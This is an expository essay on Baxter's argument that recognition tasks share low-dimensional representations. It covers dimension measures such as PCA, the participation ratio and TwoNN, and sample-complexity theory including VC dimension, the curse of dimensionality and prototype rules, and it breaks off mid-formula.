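# Low-dimensional representations of faces, characters and speech, and the argument from learning with few examples

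## The claim that many recognition tasks share one kind of representation

Pattern recognition is the study of how people and machines assign things to classes, for example when they identify a face in a photograph, a handwritten letter or a spoken word. Even a small grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, and two photographs of the same person in different light may differ in nearly all of them. Many recognition systems therefore first turn the input into a list of features, which are quantities relevant to the answer, and then apply a rule to those features. Researchers call the mapping from raw input to features a representation.

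Jonathan Baxter (1996), a machine learning researcher, proposed that faces, written characters and spoken words can each be described by a short list of features, and that a very simple rule using those features can pick out any particular face, letter or word. As evidence, Baxter observed that people learn such things from a handful of examples. The proposal is a small part of a mathematical paper about how a learner can benefit from encountering many related problems.

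### Recognising Jon

Baxter's example of a single *task* is "recognise Jon". A learner receives images labelled 1 if they show Jon and 0 if they do not, and has to find a rule that labels new images correctly. Formally, a task is a probability distribution over pairs of image and label, which determines how often each image appears and what its correct label is. "Recognise Mary" is a different task because pictures of Mary are now labelled 1 and pictures of Jon 0. All the face tasks, together with the probability of meeting each, form an *environment*. This environment contains a task for every person alive, so no learner will meet them all.

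Engineers more often treat recognizing a group of people as one problem with many possible answers than as a separate yes-or-no problem for each person. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) points out that reliable yes-or-no classifiers for the individual members combine easily into a classifier for the group. Splitting the problem up also lets researchers ask how well a learner will do with a new person, which is the question that matters for learning from few examples.

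The two stages then look like this:

input → features → answer

In symbols, each task has the form $X \xrightarrow{f} V \xrightarrow{g} A$. The representation $f$ is the same for every task in the environment, while each task has its own *output map* $g$. To recognise Jon in an image $x$, the system computes $g_{\text{Jon}}(f(x))$; to recognise Mary, it computes $g_{\text{Mary}}(f(x))$. To recognise a new person, the learner keeps $f$ and only has to find one more $g$.

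Suppose, as Baxter did for illustration, that $f$ measures the distance between a face's eyes and the length of its nose. Every photograph becomes a point on a plane. If the measurements are good, all photographs of Jon land close together, since neither quantity changes when Jon frowns or the lighting changes. Baxter named two kinds of output map that could then recognise Jon from these features. A linear map multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. This draws a straight line across the plane and labels the points on one side "Jon". A nearest-neighbour map keeps the labelled examples and gives a new image the label of the closest one. Both maps leave little to learn. The linear map has three adjustable numbers, two weights and a threshold, whereas a linear map on the raw pixels of the small photograph would have about 10,000.

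The difficulty now lies in making the measurements. To measure the distance between the eyes, a system must find them and correct for the angle of the head and the distance of the camera. But this task is the same for every face, so the system can use one method for everyone.

Two features are too few in practice. A straight line can separate Jon from everyone else only if he lies at the edge of the crowd. Someone with an average nose and average eye distance has other people on every side, so no single line can isolate that person. A nearest-neighbour map can handle people in the middle of the crowd, but it cannot distinguish two people whose measurements coincide. Adding features can help with both problems. Keeping the list of features short can therefore conflict with keeping the output map simple, although Baxter's illustration combines the two.

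### A detector that recognises only the digit "1"

A representation has to serve the whole environment. *Learning Internal Representations*, Baxter's doctoral thesis at Flinders University in Australia (Baxter, 1994), illustrates this with an extreme case, which also appears in a conference paper of the same title (Baxter, 1995). The case is a function that outputs "yes" for any image of a handwritten 1, whatever its position, slant or writer, and "no" for any other image. No representation could be better for the task "is this a 1?" It has one feature with two values, and a learner needs only one positive and one negative example to find out what each value means. But building the function requires already having solved the problem, and the function is close to useless for any other character.

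Baxter's measure of a representation makes "close to useless" exact. Draw a task from the environment, pick the best available output map for it, note the error that remains, and average over tasks:

$$E(f,Q)=\int \inf_{g\in G} E(g\circ f,\,P)\;dQ(P)$$

Here $P$ is a task, $Q$ the environment, $G$ the set of available output maps, and $E(g\circ f, P)$ the expected error of the combined system on that task. In a simple example, the environment is the ten digits, all equally likely. In each task, half the images show the target digit and the other half are an even mixture of the remaining nine. The detector makes no errors on "is this a 1?". On "is this a 7?", it outputs "no" for every 7, but also for eight of the nine other digits. The learner's best rule is to answer "7" whenever the detector outputs "no", which is wrong on four ninths of all images, or 44 per cent, compared with 50 per cent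 for random guessing. The average error over the ten tasks is 40 per cent. If the environment also contains the alphabet and a few thousand Japanese characters, the average rises almost to chance.

A good representation for characters has to keep whatever distinguishes any character from any other, and can discard the rest. Baxter concluded that a single task does not contain enough information to determine such a representation, but that many similar tasks may. Most of the thesis consists of theorems about how many tasks are needed.

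### What "shared" means

The word "shared" can be read in two ways. On the within-domain reading, all tasks in a domain (faces, characters or spoken words) use one representation, but that representation may differ between domains. On the cross-domain reading, tasks in all three domains use the same representation.

Baxter claimed only that tasks within the same domain share a representation. According to the 1995 paper, a representation suited to one face should suit all faces, and a representation of words should be good for all words, to some extent regardless of language. The 1996 paper extends the idea from faces to characters and speech, and refers to low-dimensional representations in the plural. Baxter (1998), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, likewise treated face recognition and character recognition as separate environments, each with its own distribution over tasks.

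On this account, recognition has the same form in all three domains, a fixed mapping to features followed by a simple rule for each class. The cross-domain reading is a much stronger claim, that the domains share the mapping itself. This cannot be literally true of faces and speech without some further stage, because a function that takes pixels as input cannot take sound. It is at least a coherent hypothesis for faces and characters, since both are images. But evidence that one set of features works for all faces does not support it, because eye distance does not help tell an A from a B.

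### From built-in bias to the argument from few examples

The idea that fast learning depends on a good representation is older than Baxter's thesis. The thesis opens with a problem that Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat had set out two years earlier in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). They split a learner's expected error into two parts. Bias is the gap between the best possible prediction and the learner's average prediction over all the training sets it might have received. Variance is how much its predictions vary from one training set to another. A learner that assumes almost nothing can have very low bias, but its variance is high unless it has a huge number of examples. Geman and colleagues judged that a training set large enough for recognizing handwritten characters in full generality, with any pen on any surface in any light, "exists only in theory".

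People seem to be a counterexample, since children, as Geman and colleagues noted, often memorise a word after hearing it once or twice. They replied that a learner can escape the dilemma by giving up generality, as long as its initial assumptions suit the problem. If an engineer could build in a representation that stays the same however an object is presented, learning a new object would mean "merely storing a label". But such a machine could not distinguish an upright object from the same object upside down.

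They backed this with an experiment on handwritten numerals, stored as 16 by 16 grids of black and white cells. The output map was a nearest-neighbour rule that consults several neighbours, and they ran it with two measures of distance. One counts the cells in which two images differ. The other measures how far one image must be deformed to match the other, so shifting a numeral adds nothing to the distance and a slightly different slant in one stroke adds little. With the cell-counting distance, the rule at its best did about as well as a trained neural network. With the deformation distance, it did significantly better. Because the rule was the same in both runs, the whole gain came from the better measure of similarity.

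Geman and colleagues thought that the important properties must be largely built in, and doubted that a machine could learn them from examples in any practical sense. Baxter agreed that a learner needs such properties, but thought it could extract them from the other tasks in its environment. Both sides took quick learning as a sign that the learner already has most of what it needs to recognize a new class before it sees the first example.

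The thesis turns that thought into an inference. If these environments do have representations, Baxter wrote, the small number of examples from which people learn words and characters is "strong evidence" that the set of output maps is small, and the ability to learn a face from a single example points to an even smaller set. The 1995 paper adds the condition that brains use the mechanism it describes. Neither version concludes anything about the number of features, and in the formal scheme of both works the middle term $V$, which contains the features, is "an arbitrary set". A small number of features became part of the claim in 1996, when Baxter cited human learning in a footnote as a sign that low-dimensional representations exist. The journal version, *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Learning to Learn via Multiple Task Sampling* (Baxter, 1997), treats a common feature set and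 a low-dimensional representation as equivalent.

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. People learn new faces, characters and spoken words from few examples.
2. Few examples suffice only if the output map is simple.
3. A simple output map gives the right answers only if the representation has already done the hard work, so that what distinguishes the classes is plain in the features.
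4. The representation that does this is low-dimensional: it has far fewer features than the raw input has numbers.

Premise 1 is a psychological claim. Premise 2 is a statistical one, and proving that a simple map can be learned from few examples does not justify its "only if", because that does not prove that nothing else can be learned from few. Premise 3 is close to a truism, and Geman and colleagues cite a blunt version of it from James Anderson and Edward Rosenfeld: "A good representation does most of the work." Premise 4 does not follow from the others, because a representation can make a problem easy by shortening the list of features, rearranging it, or making it longer.

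Baxter saw this. The same footnote that appeals to human learning concedes that the representation may not be lower-dimensional in the strict sense, and that what matters is the simplicity of the map from features to answer. The concession gives up premise 4 and keeps premise 3, which takes the claim back to roughly where the thesis had left it. The experiment with numerals fits this weaker claim well. Nobody cut the 256 cells down to a few features; changing the distance between images was enough to make a simple rule work better. (It was not a test of learning from one or two examples, so it bears on premise 3 and not on premise 2.)

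Edelman and Intrator (1997) defended premise 4 on separate grounds. In *Learning as Extraction of Low-Dimensional Representations*, they argued that low dimensionality is especially important for learning because the number of examples needed for a given level of performance grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each feature is divided into ten intervals, two features give a hundred cells and ten features give ten billion, so a learner that needs an example in every cell would need at least ten billion examples for ten features. This argument infers few dimensions from few examples without relying on the output map. However, it assumes that the learner has to cover the space with examples. A learner that considers only weighted sums gains just one adjustable number with each extra feature, so the number of examples it needs grows much more slowly. The simpler the output map,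 the less obvious it is that the features must be few.

Baxter thought the existence of these representations was an empirical question, not one that mathematics could settle. In the thesis, Baxter proposed two ways to answer it: examine the brains of animals that learn, or try to learn a representation for the environment and see whether it works. Baxter warned in 1998 that if an environment has no small set of good features, any set a learner finds will work very poorly.

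## What "low-dimensional" can mean and how it is measured

Whether a representation is low-dimensional depends on what one counts. The simplest count is the number of stored features. A grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000, and Baxter's description of a face by eye distance and nose length has two. But this number can overstate how much the data vary. If a camera saved every photograph twice in one file, the number of features would double to 20,000, but the faces would vary no more than before. Researchers also use three counts of the variation: the number of principal components that carry a stated share of the variance, the effective dimension and the intrinsic dimension. On the same set of images, these three can differ by a factor of about a hundred.

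### Counting directions of variation

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which data vary most. Suppose someone measures the eye distance and nose length of many people and plots each person as a point on a plane. Both measurements have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 5. People with widely spaced eyes also tend to have long noses, so the points form a cloud stretched along the diagonal. PCA shifts the cloud so that its mean is at the origin, then rotates the axes so that one points along the cloud's longest direction. These new axes are the principal components. If the covariance of the two measurements (the average product of their deviations from the mean) is 4, the variance is 5 + 4 = 9 along the first component and 5 − 4 = 1 along the second. The first accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance, so dropping the second leaves one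 number per face and loses little information.

With 10,000 pixels the procedure is the same. The variances and covariances of all the pixels form a square table, the covariance matrix $C$. Each principal component is a direction $v$ for which $Cv=\lambda v$, and the number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue, is the variance of the data along that direction. The components come in order of decreasing variance, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the first $J$ of them carry this share of the total:

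$$\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_J}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_p}$$

where $p$ is the number of pixels. To measure dimension this way, a researcher chooses a share, often 95 per cent, and counts the components that reach it.

The number of components counted can depend heavily on the share of variance they are required to explain. If a set of photographs varies in only ten directions, with variance 9 in one and 1 in each of the other nine, the total variance is 18. One component explains half of it, but reaching 80 per cent takes seven components, 90 per cent takes nine, and 95 per cent takes all ten.

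The participation ratio avoids the choice of a threshold, and is the usual measure of effective dimension:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If $n$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is exactly $n$. In the example it is $18^2/(81+9)=324/90=3.6$, although ten directions vary, because the largest direction contributes 81 of the 90 in the denominator. An eleventh direction with a variance of 0.001 would raise a strict count from ten to eleven but leave the ratio at 3.6. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, describes a similar case, where signals between two groups of neurons formally use ten dimensions but have an effective dimension close to two.

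### A shifted letter

PCA and the participation ratio both measure variation along straight lines, but many changes to an image follow curves. For example, three numbers describe every image of a printed letter that can move sideways, move up or down, and rotate, so the images form a three-dimensional surface in the space of 10,000 pixels. This surface is curved. If it were flat, the average of any two images on it would also lie on it, but the average of a letter on the left and the same letter on the right is two faint letters, which no shift or rotation of the original can produce.

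A single black dot that moves along one row of 100 pixels shows how large the effect can be. Any two of its 100 positions give images that differ in exactly two pixels, so all the images are equally far apart. PCA finds 99 directions with equal variance, and the participation ratio is 99, even though one number, the dot's position, describes every image. Between two positions, the dot partly shades both pixels, so the images form a continuous line with a corner at every pixel. The effect is weaker for a full letter because its shifted copies overlap more.

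The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent quantities needed to describe the data in a small neighbourhood of each point. It is one for the moving dot and three for the letter. A manifold is a smooth surface of any dimension, and the manifold hypothesis is the idea that real data lie on or near a manifold of few dimensions.

| | Stored features | Components for 95% of variance | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension |
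|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs varying in ten directions | 10,000 | 10 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Dot moving along one row | 10,000 | 95 | 99 | 1 |

The effective dimension can thus be well below the intrinsic dimension or far above it. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, proposed that intrinsic dimension reflects which variables a group of neurons encodes, while embedding dimension, the number of directions the activity spreads over, reflects how the neurons process that information. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, found that two common ways the brain encodes information produce shapes so curved that the usual linear methods would miss them completely.

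### Estimating intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

No formula gives the intrinsic dimension of real photographs, so researchers estimate it from the distances between data points. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, a method that uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

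Each data point has a nearest neighbour at distance $r_1$ and a second-nearest at distance $r_2$. If the data are spread evenly nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$ around the point. In $d$ dimensions, a ball of half that radius has $(1/2)^d$ of the volume, so the chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is one half on a line, one quarter on a plane and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. More generally, the chance that the ratio $\mu=r_2/r_1$ exceeds $m$ is $m^{-d}$ for any $m \ge 1$. This chance does not depend on how densely the points are packed, because packing them more tightly shrinks both distances by the same factor.

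The method turns this around and works out $d$ from the observed ratios:

1. For every point, find the two nearest neighbours and compute $\mu$.
2. Sort the ratios, and for each one find $F(\mu)$, the fraction of ratios that are no larger.
3. Discard the largest 10 per cent of the ratios, since a few extreme values can distort the result.
4. Plot $-\log(1-F(\mu))$ against $\log\mu$ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate of $d$.

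Facco and colleagues tried this on 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. PCA would find three directions of variation, but TwoNN gave 2.01. On a 20-dimensional set with many outliers, the third step, discarding the largest ratios, raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

### How samples and noise distort the estimates

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, tested eight methods on surfaces of known dimension, drawing 100 random samples for each setting. These are the average TwoNN estimates for four of the settings:

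| Surface | True dimension | 500 points | 2,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, even sampling | 5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Sphere, even sampling | 20 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| Sphere, uneven sampling | 20 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Sphere, even sampling with noise | 5 | 7.0 | 7.8 |

The method works well in five dimensions, but its estimate for the 20-dimensional sphere is too low. The derivation assumes that the surface is flat and the points are evenly spread as far as each point's second-nearest neighbour. This assumption fails in high dimensions, where even the nearest points are far away. Four times as much data barely helps, because the number of points needed to fill a space at a given spacing grows exponentially with its dimension.

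Uneven sampling causes much larger errors. With 500 points, the method estimated 5.9 dimensions for a ten-dimensional sphere and 5.7 for the 20-dimensional one, so its estimates did not distinguish the two. If some kinds of picture are much more common than others in a collection of face photographs, a low estimate may therefore reflect the uneven sampling more than the dimension of faces.

Noise raises the estimate, and more data makes this worse because the nearest neighbours get closer, until most of the distance between them is noise, which points in every direction. Facco and colleagues suggested repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets and looking for a range of sizes over which it stays constant. They tested this on 50,000 points from a flat sheet with faint noise in 20 directions. The estimate settled at 2, the dimension of the sheet, with subsets of about 1,000 points,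 and rose with larger subsets. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it more robust to noise and lets researchers change the scale of the measurement directly. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) keeps the distance ratios but replaces the line fit with an average, after a tuning stage that sets two constants.

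The methods can also disagree widely on images. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux ran the same eight methods on 698 computer images of a sculpted face. Only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one) vary, so the dimension should be three. TwoNN gave 3.5, and four of the others gave between 4 and 6. A version of PCA that works on small neighbourhoods and corrects for curvature gave 25.7, although it had been among the best methods on the artificial surfaces. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux think that, with thousands of pixels, many tiny variances add up and inflate its estimate. A published figure for the intrinsic dimension of an image collection therefore means little without the method and the sample size.

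The participation ratio has the same two weaknesses. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025), Chun, Canatar and colleagues studied what happens when researchers record only some of the neurons in a brain area and show the animal only some of the possible images. For $P$ images, $Q$ neurons and a true participation ratio $\gamma$, the ordinary estimate approximately follows

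$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}}\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1\gamma$$

provided all three numbers are large and no image or neuron has a much stronger response than the others. With 200 images, 100 neurons and a true value of 50, the right-hand side is 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.035, which gives an estimate of about 29. For an artificial network, where researchers can read out every feature, the middle term all but disappears. But 100 images would still turn a true value of 50 into about 33.

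The error arises because the formula averages products over pairs of images and pairs of neurons, and some of these pairs match an item with itself. Such pairs make up a tenth of all pairs among ten images but almost none among a million. Chun and colleagues corrected the estimate by leaving out the products from these pairs. To deal with noise, they multiplied values across two recordings of the same neurons responding to the same images, so that independent errors average out. On brain recordings from mice, macaques and humans, the corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as they removed images or neurons, while the ordinary one fell. Nobody knows the true dimension of these brain areas, so stability is the best available check there. On artificial data with a known dimension of 50, the corrected estimate was also close to 50.

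Noise can matter even more than sample size. In the ten-direction example, adding independent noise with a variance of 0.01 to each of the 10,000 pixels raises the total variance from 18 to 118. The sum of squares hardly changes, so the participation ratio rises from 3.6 to about 152.

### The domain, the class and the class centres

A statement such as "faces are low-dimensional" can refer to three sets of points: the domain, which contains all photographs of all people; a single class manifold, such as all photographs of Jon; or the set of class centres, with one average point for each person. *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) can cause confusion here because its estimate of about 50 degrees of freedom, for pictures of a million pixels, applies to one person's face, whose muscles can move in about that many ways. The estimate does not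 measure how many features distinguish one person from another.

Two invented cases show how much the three dimensions can differ. In the first, light and pose change the photographs of thousands of people along three directions, each with a variance of 100. The class centres differ along 100 other directions, each with a variance of 1. The participation ratio is 3 for each class and 100 for the centres. For the whole domain it is $(300+100)^2/(30{,}000+100)$, or about 5.3.

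The second case has only two symbols, equally common, but people write each in many styles. Each class varies along 50 directions, with a variance of 1 in each direction. The centres of the two classes lie ten units apart along another direction, which adds a variance of 25.

| Participation ratio of | One class | The class centres | The whole domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people, varying light and pose | 3 | 100 | 5.3 |
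| Two symbols, many writing styles | 50 | 1 | 8.3 |

In the case with many people, keeping only the three largest principal components would retain 75 per cent of the variance but lose everything that distinguishes one person from another. PCA ranks directions by how much the images vary along them, and the directions with the most variation are not necessarily the most useful for recognition.

The centres of the two symbols have a low dimension because two points always lie on a line. Likewise, the centres of the ten digits span at most nine dimensions, whatever people's handwriting is like. A low dimension for the centres is informative only if there are many more classes than dimensions.

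The make-up of a collection also affects which dimension an estimator measures. If the collection has hundreds of photographs of each person, a photograph's two nearest neighbours usually show the same person, so TwoNN measures the dimension of a class. With only one photograph per person, the neighbours must show other people, so the estimate reflects differences in identity as well as in light and pose.

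### Which dimension the 1996 claim needs

Baxter's definition of a low-dimensional representation counts the features that the mapping produces. This count alone restricts almost nothing because, as Baxter noted in the 1996 paper, a single real number can carry an infinite amount of information. For example, interleaving the digits of an eye distance of 6.2 and a nose length of 4.8 gives 64.28, a single feature from which both measurements can be recovered. Requiring a simple output map rules this out, since a weight and a threshold applied to the interleaved number cannot make the same division as a sloping line on the plane of eye distance and nose length. The claim therefore requires a short list of features on which a simple rule can separate the classes.

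If the raw photographs had a low intrinsic dimension, a few numbers would be enough to describe how each photograph differs from similar ones. But some of those numbers would describe light and pose, and the photographs of different people could still be too entangled for a simple rule to separate. A low dimension would therefore not show that a simple rule can tell people apart using a few features. Measuring a low dimension for each person's photographs separately would not show this either, because it leaves open how many features distinguish one person from another.

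The dimension of the class centres comes closest, provided it is measured on the features rather than the pixels. Averaging images of a letter in every possible position gives a blur, so the centres mean little until the representation has removed such differences. Baxter's thesis, *Learning Internal Representations*, therefore calls for a mapping whose output stays relatively unchanged when a character is transformed but still recognisable. Such a mapping shrinks each class towards a point, and the dimension of the centres is the number of directions over which those points spread. If there are only a few directions, a short list of weighted sums can record where every centre lies. A short list cannot preserve all the distances between people if there are thousands of directions, though it may preserve enough to tell them apart.

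Baxter concedes in a footnote that the representation may not be "strictly lower dimensional" than the input. Here, dimension means the number of stored features. A representation with more features than the photograph has pixels would still have a low effective dimension if its class centres varied along only 50 directions. But the footnote's weaker claim, that the output map must be simple, does not require any of the four counts to be low.

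## Why a simple output map needs few examples

The weaker claim in Baxter's footnote depends on a simple output map needing few examples. Suppose a learner has already learned the representation from other tasks, so we count only the examples it needs for one new task. It must use labelled photographs of Jon and of other people to choose one output map from a set of candidates. The number of photographs it needs depends on how many different labellings the candidates can produce.

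### Capacity

There are eight ways to label three points on a plane "Jon" or "not Jon". If the points are not all in a line, some straight line separates the Jons from the others for each labelling. Any four points have at least one labelling that no straight line can separate. For example, if the points are the corners of a square and two opposite corners are labelled "Jon", no straight line separates them from the other two.

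The standard measure of the capacity of a set of rules is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) show in *Understanding Machine Learning* that linear rules on $k$ features have a VC dimension of $k+1$. That is 3 for eye distance and nose length, where the rules are straight lines on a plane, and 10,001 for the pixels of the small photograph.

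High capacity makes learning harder because when a set of rules can fit any labels, fitting the given ones is no evidence that a rule is right. Suppose the set can label 50 photographs in every possible way, and the learner has seen the labels of 25. Every labelling of the other 25 still agrees with some rule that fits the examples, so the examples give no information about the rest. From this, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive a limit on all learning methods. For any method, there is a task that one of the rules solves perfectly, but on which the method, given 25 examples, has at least a one in seven chance of an error rate of 12.5 per cent or more. For a linear rule on 10,000 pixels, even 5,000 examples can be too few for the same reason.

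A rule's capacity often equals its number of adjustable parameters, but it can be much larger. For example, a rule with one feature $x$ and one parameter $\theta$ that answers "yes" when $\sin(\theta x)$ is positive has infinite capacity, because some value of $\theta$ will produce any pattern of answers on suitably chosen points, however many there are. A short list of features therefore guarantees little unless we also specify the kind of rule that uses them.

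### How fast the error falls

If some rule in the set fits the task perfectly, and the learner picks a rule that agrees with all its examples, the error falls roughly as

$$\text{error}\approx\frac{d}{m}$$

where $d$ is the capacity and $m$ the number of examples. Baxter gave this rate in 1998, leaving out logarithmic factors. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that a learner can do without the logarithmic factor that multiplies $d$, if it takes a majority vote among rules trained on overlapping subsets of the examples. Earlier lower bounds imply that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

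| Linear rule on | Capacity | Examples that can be too few | Examples at which $d/m$ is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| 50 features | 51 | 25 | 510 |
| 10,000 pixels | 10,001 | 5,000 | 100,010 |

The last column is useful for comparing the rows, but not for predicting how many examples a real learner needs. The formula omits constants, which can be large in the proven guarantees. Baxter quotes a typical theorem that covers every distribution of photographs and does not assume that any rule is perfect. For a linear rule on two features, the theorem requires about 133,000 examples to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true error exceeds the error on the examples by no more than ten percentage points. Far fewer may be enough on an ordinary task.

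When no rule in the set is perfect, learning is slower. The gap between the learner's error and that of the best available rule then shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/m}$, so halving it takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many. This can happen even when the labels are not random. A photograph either shows Jon or does not, but the features may be too crude for any line to separate the two cases. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks of this kind and obtains a faster rate only for sets in which any two rules disagree on a limited number of inputs. Two lines across a plane disagree on infinitely many, so the faster rate does not apply to linear rules. A poor representation therefore raises both the lowest error the learner can reach and the number of examples it needs to get close to that error.

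### The curse of dimensionality

The number of examples a linear rule needs grows only in proportion to the number of features, but other output maps need many more examples for each added feature. A learner that assumes only smoothness, meaning that faces with similar features usually have the same label, has to cover the whole feature space with examples, as in Edelman and Intrator's argument. If each feature is divided into ten intervals, two features give 100 cells to cover and ten features give ten billion.

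Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David turn this count into a theorem. If each cell contains a point, and the smoothness assumption is loose enough that neighbouring points may have different labels, then every labelling of the points is possible. As with the 25 unseen photographs, a learner that has seen half of the points must guess the rest and will get about half of those wrong, which is a quarter of the total. So on some tasks with two features, 50 examples leave an error of about a quarter, and on some tasks with ten features, five billion examples do no better. With $k$ features, smooth rules can label $10^k$ points in every possible way, while linear rules can do so for only $k+1$.

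Researchers call this problem the curse of dimensionality. The mathematician Richard Bellman described it in 1961, according to *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026). It also affects how quickly more examples reduce the error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove an upper bound on the error of the nearest-neighbour rule. With $m$ examples and $k$ features, the part of the bound that depends on $m$ shrinks as $m^{-1/(k+1)}$. Halving that part takes 8 times as many examples with two features and 2,048 times as many with ten. For a linear rule that can fit the task perfectly, twice as many examples are enough, however many features there are.

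Stronger smoothness can offset the curse. If a learner has to estimate a quantity that varies smoothly with $k$ features, it needs about

$$m\approx\varepsilon^{-(2s+k)/s}$$

examples to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$, leaving out constants. Here $s$ measures smoothness, roughly as the number of times one can differentiate the function. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* derives this from a result by the statistician Charles Stone. For an error of 0.1 and $s=1$, two features require about 10,000 examples and ten features about a trillion. But if $s=5$, ten features also require only about 10,000. What drives the cost is the number of features relative to the smoothness.

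The learner can also assume that the answer depends on only a few quantities computed from the input, which a low-dimensional representation provides. The number of examples needed then grows exponentially with the number of these quantities instead of the number of pixels. In the simplest version, the quantities are weighted sums of the pixels. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a book-length survey of neural network design, calls this version unrealistic in typical applications. Its example is blurring, which reduces an image to a few weighted sums and keeps most of the meaning but loses substantial information. This objection does not apply to Baxter's proposal in general, because Baxter's mapping need not be a weighted sum.

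Baxter gave linear and nearest-neighbour maps as examples of a simple output map, but extra features affect them differently. A nearest-neighbour rule is simple to describe and has no weights to adjust, but it can reproduce any labelling of the examples it stores, so its capacity has no limit. It can learn from few examples if there are few features, or if each person's photographs form a tight group far from everyone else's. Edelman and Intrator's argument therefore applies to a nearest-neighbour rule only when the photographs don't form such groups.

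### Fifty weights and one photograph

Suppose a good representation of faces has 50 features. A linear rule on those features has 51 adjustable numbers and, in the worst case, needs on the order of 50 examples. But Baxter's argument starts from the observation that people learn a face from one example, or a word from a handful.

Cutting the number of features further would not close this gap, because a lower bound cited by Hanneke does not depend on capacity. To reach an error of at most 10 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, a learner choosing from any set of three or more rules needs at least 42 examples in the worst case. This is because two rules may differ only on uncommon photographs, such as those taken in profile. If these make up just over a tenth of all photographs, 42 random examples will include none of them about once in a hundred times, and the learner can then only guess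 between the two rules. Low capacity can explain why 50 features need far fewer examples than 10,000 pixels, but it cannot guarantee learning from one example. For that, the learner needs advance information about what the classes look like or which rules are likely.

### The prototype rule

A prototype rule assumes that each class clusters around a centre. It averages the examples of each class and gives a new item the label of the nearest average. If the averages for Jon and for other people are $a$ and $b$, a new point $v$ is closer to Jon's average exactly when

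$$(a-b)\cdot v>\frac{|a|^2-|b|^2}{2}$$

This rule is linear because its left side is a weighted sum of the features and its right side is a threshold. The 50 weights are the differences between the two averages, so the learner does not have to search for them. A label gives one yes-or-no answer, but its photograph supplies 50 measurements, so one photograph of Jon gives an estimate of all 50 coordinates of Jon's centre. The learner may already have the average for other people from earlier tasks.

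The rule has a capacity of 51, the same as a linear rule, because with the two centres in suitable places it can draw any boundary that a linear rule can. The saving therefore does not come from lower capacity, and the worst-case limits still apply. For instance, the rule can fail if the two classes form long, thin strips lying side by side. One example from the left end of the first strip and one from the right end of the second would put the boundary across the strips instead of between them.

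When classes do cluster around their centres, one example of each can be enough to classify new cases accurately. In the earlier case of two symbols, the centres are ten units apart and the variance is 1 along each of 50 other directions. If the variation follows a bell curve, one example of each symbol gives an error below one in a thousand. With centres only five units apart, the error is about 15 per cent after one example of each symbol and about half a per cent after five, because averaging brings the estimated centres closer to the true ones. The error depends on how far apart the classes are compared with their spread. Guarantees based on the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest data point relative to the size of the data, likewise need not depend on the number of features.

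### A prior over face classifiers

A learner can also treat some output maps as more probable than others before it sees any examples. In Bayesian statistics, a prior assigns these probabilities, and each example then lowers the probability of the maps that disagree with it.

Baxter applied this to a neural network large enough to solve any face recognition task. Some settings of its weights recognise Jon, others recognise Mary, and others detect smiles or big noses. Most settings do nothing useful. If the prior gives probability only to the settings that classify faces, one photograph labelled "Jon" reduces the probability of every other person's classifier to nearly zero, because those classifiers output "no" for it. The smile detector remains plausible if Jon is smiling, but a photograph of him frowning rules it out. Baxter estimated that the network would typically need thousands of examples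 with the broad priors that engineers usually choose.

Baxter suggested that a few more photographs of Jon, with and without a beard and so on, would eliminate every other classifier. They would not eliminate the classifier for men, which is also on Baxter's list, because it outputs "yes" for every photograph of Jon. Ruling it out takes a photograph of another man labelled "not Jon".

A positive example is informative because it rules out almost every candidate classifier. If there is one candidate for each of eight billion people, a photograph of Jon labeled "Jon" eliminates all but one of them, while a stranger's photograph labeled "not Jon" eliminates only one. Picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 yes-or-no answers if each answer halves the field, so the single label "Jon" gives as much information as 33 such answers, regardless of the number of features.

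The prior has to be in place before the examples arrive. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David make this precise by giving every rule $h$ a description of $|h|$ bits in some fixed language, with shorter descriptions for the rules the learner considers more likely. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error of every rule exceeds its error on the examples by at most

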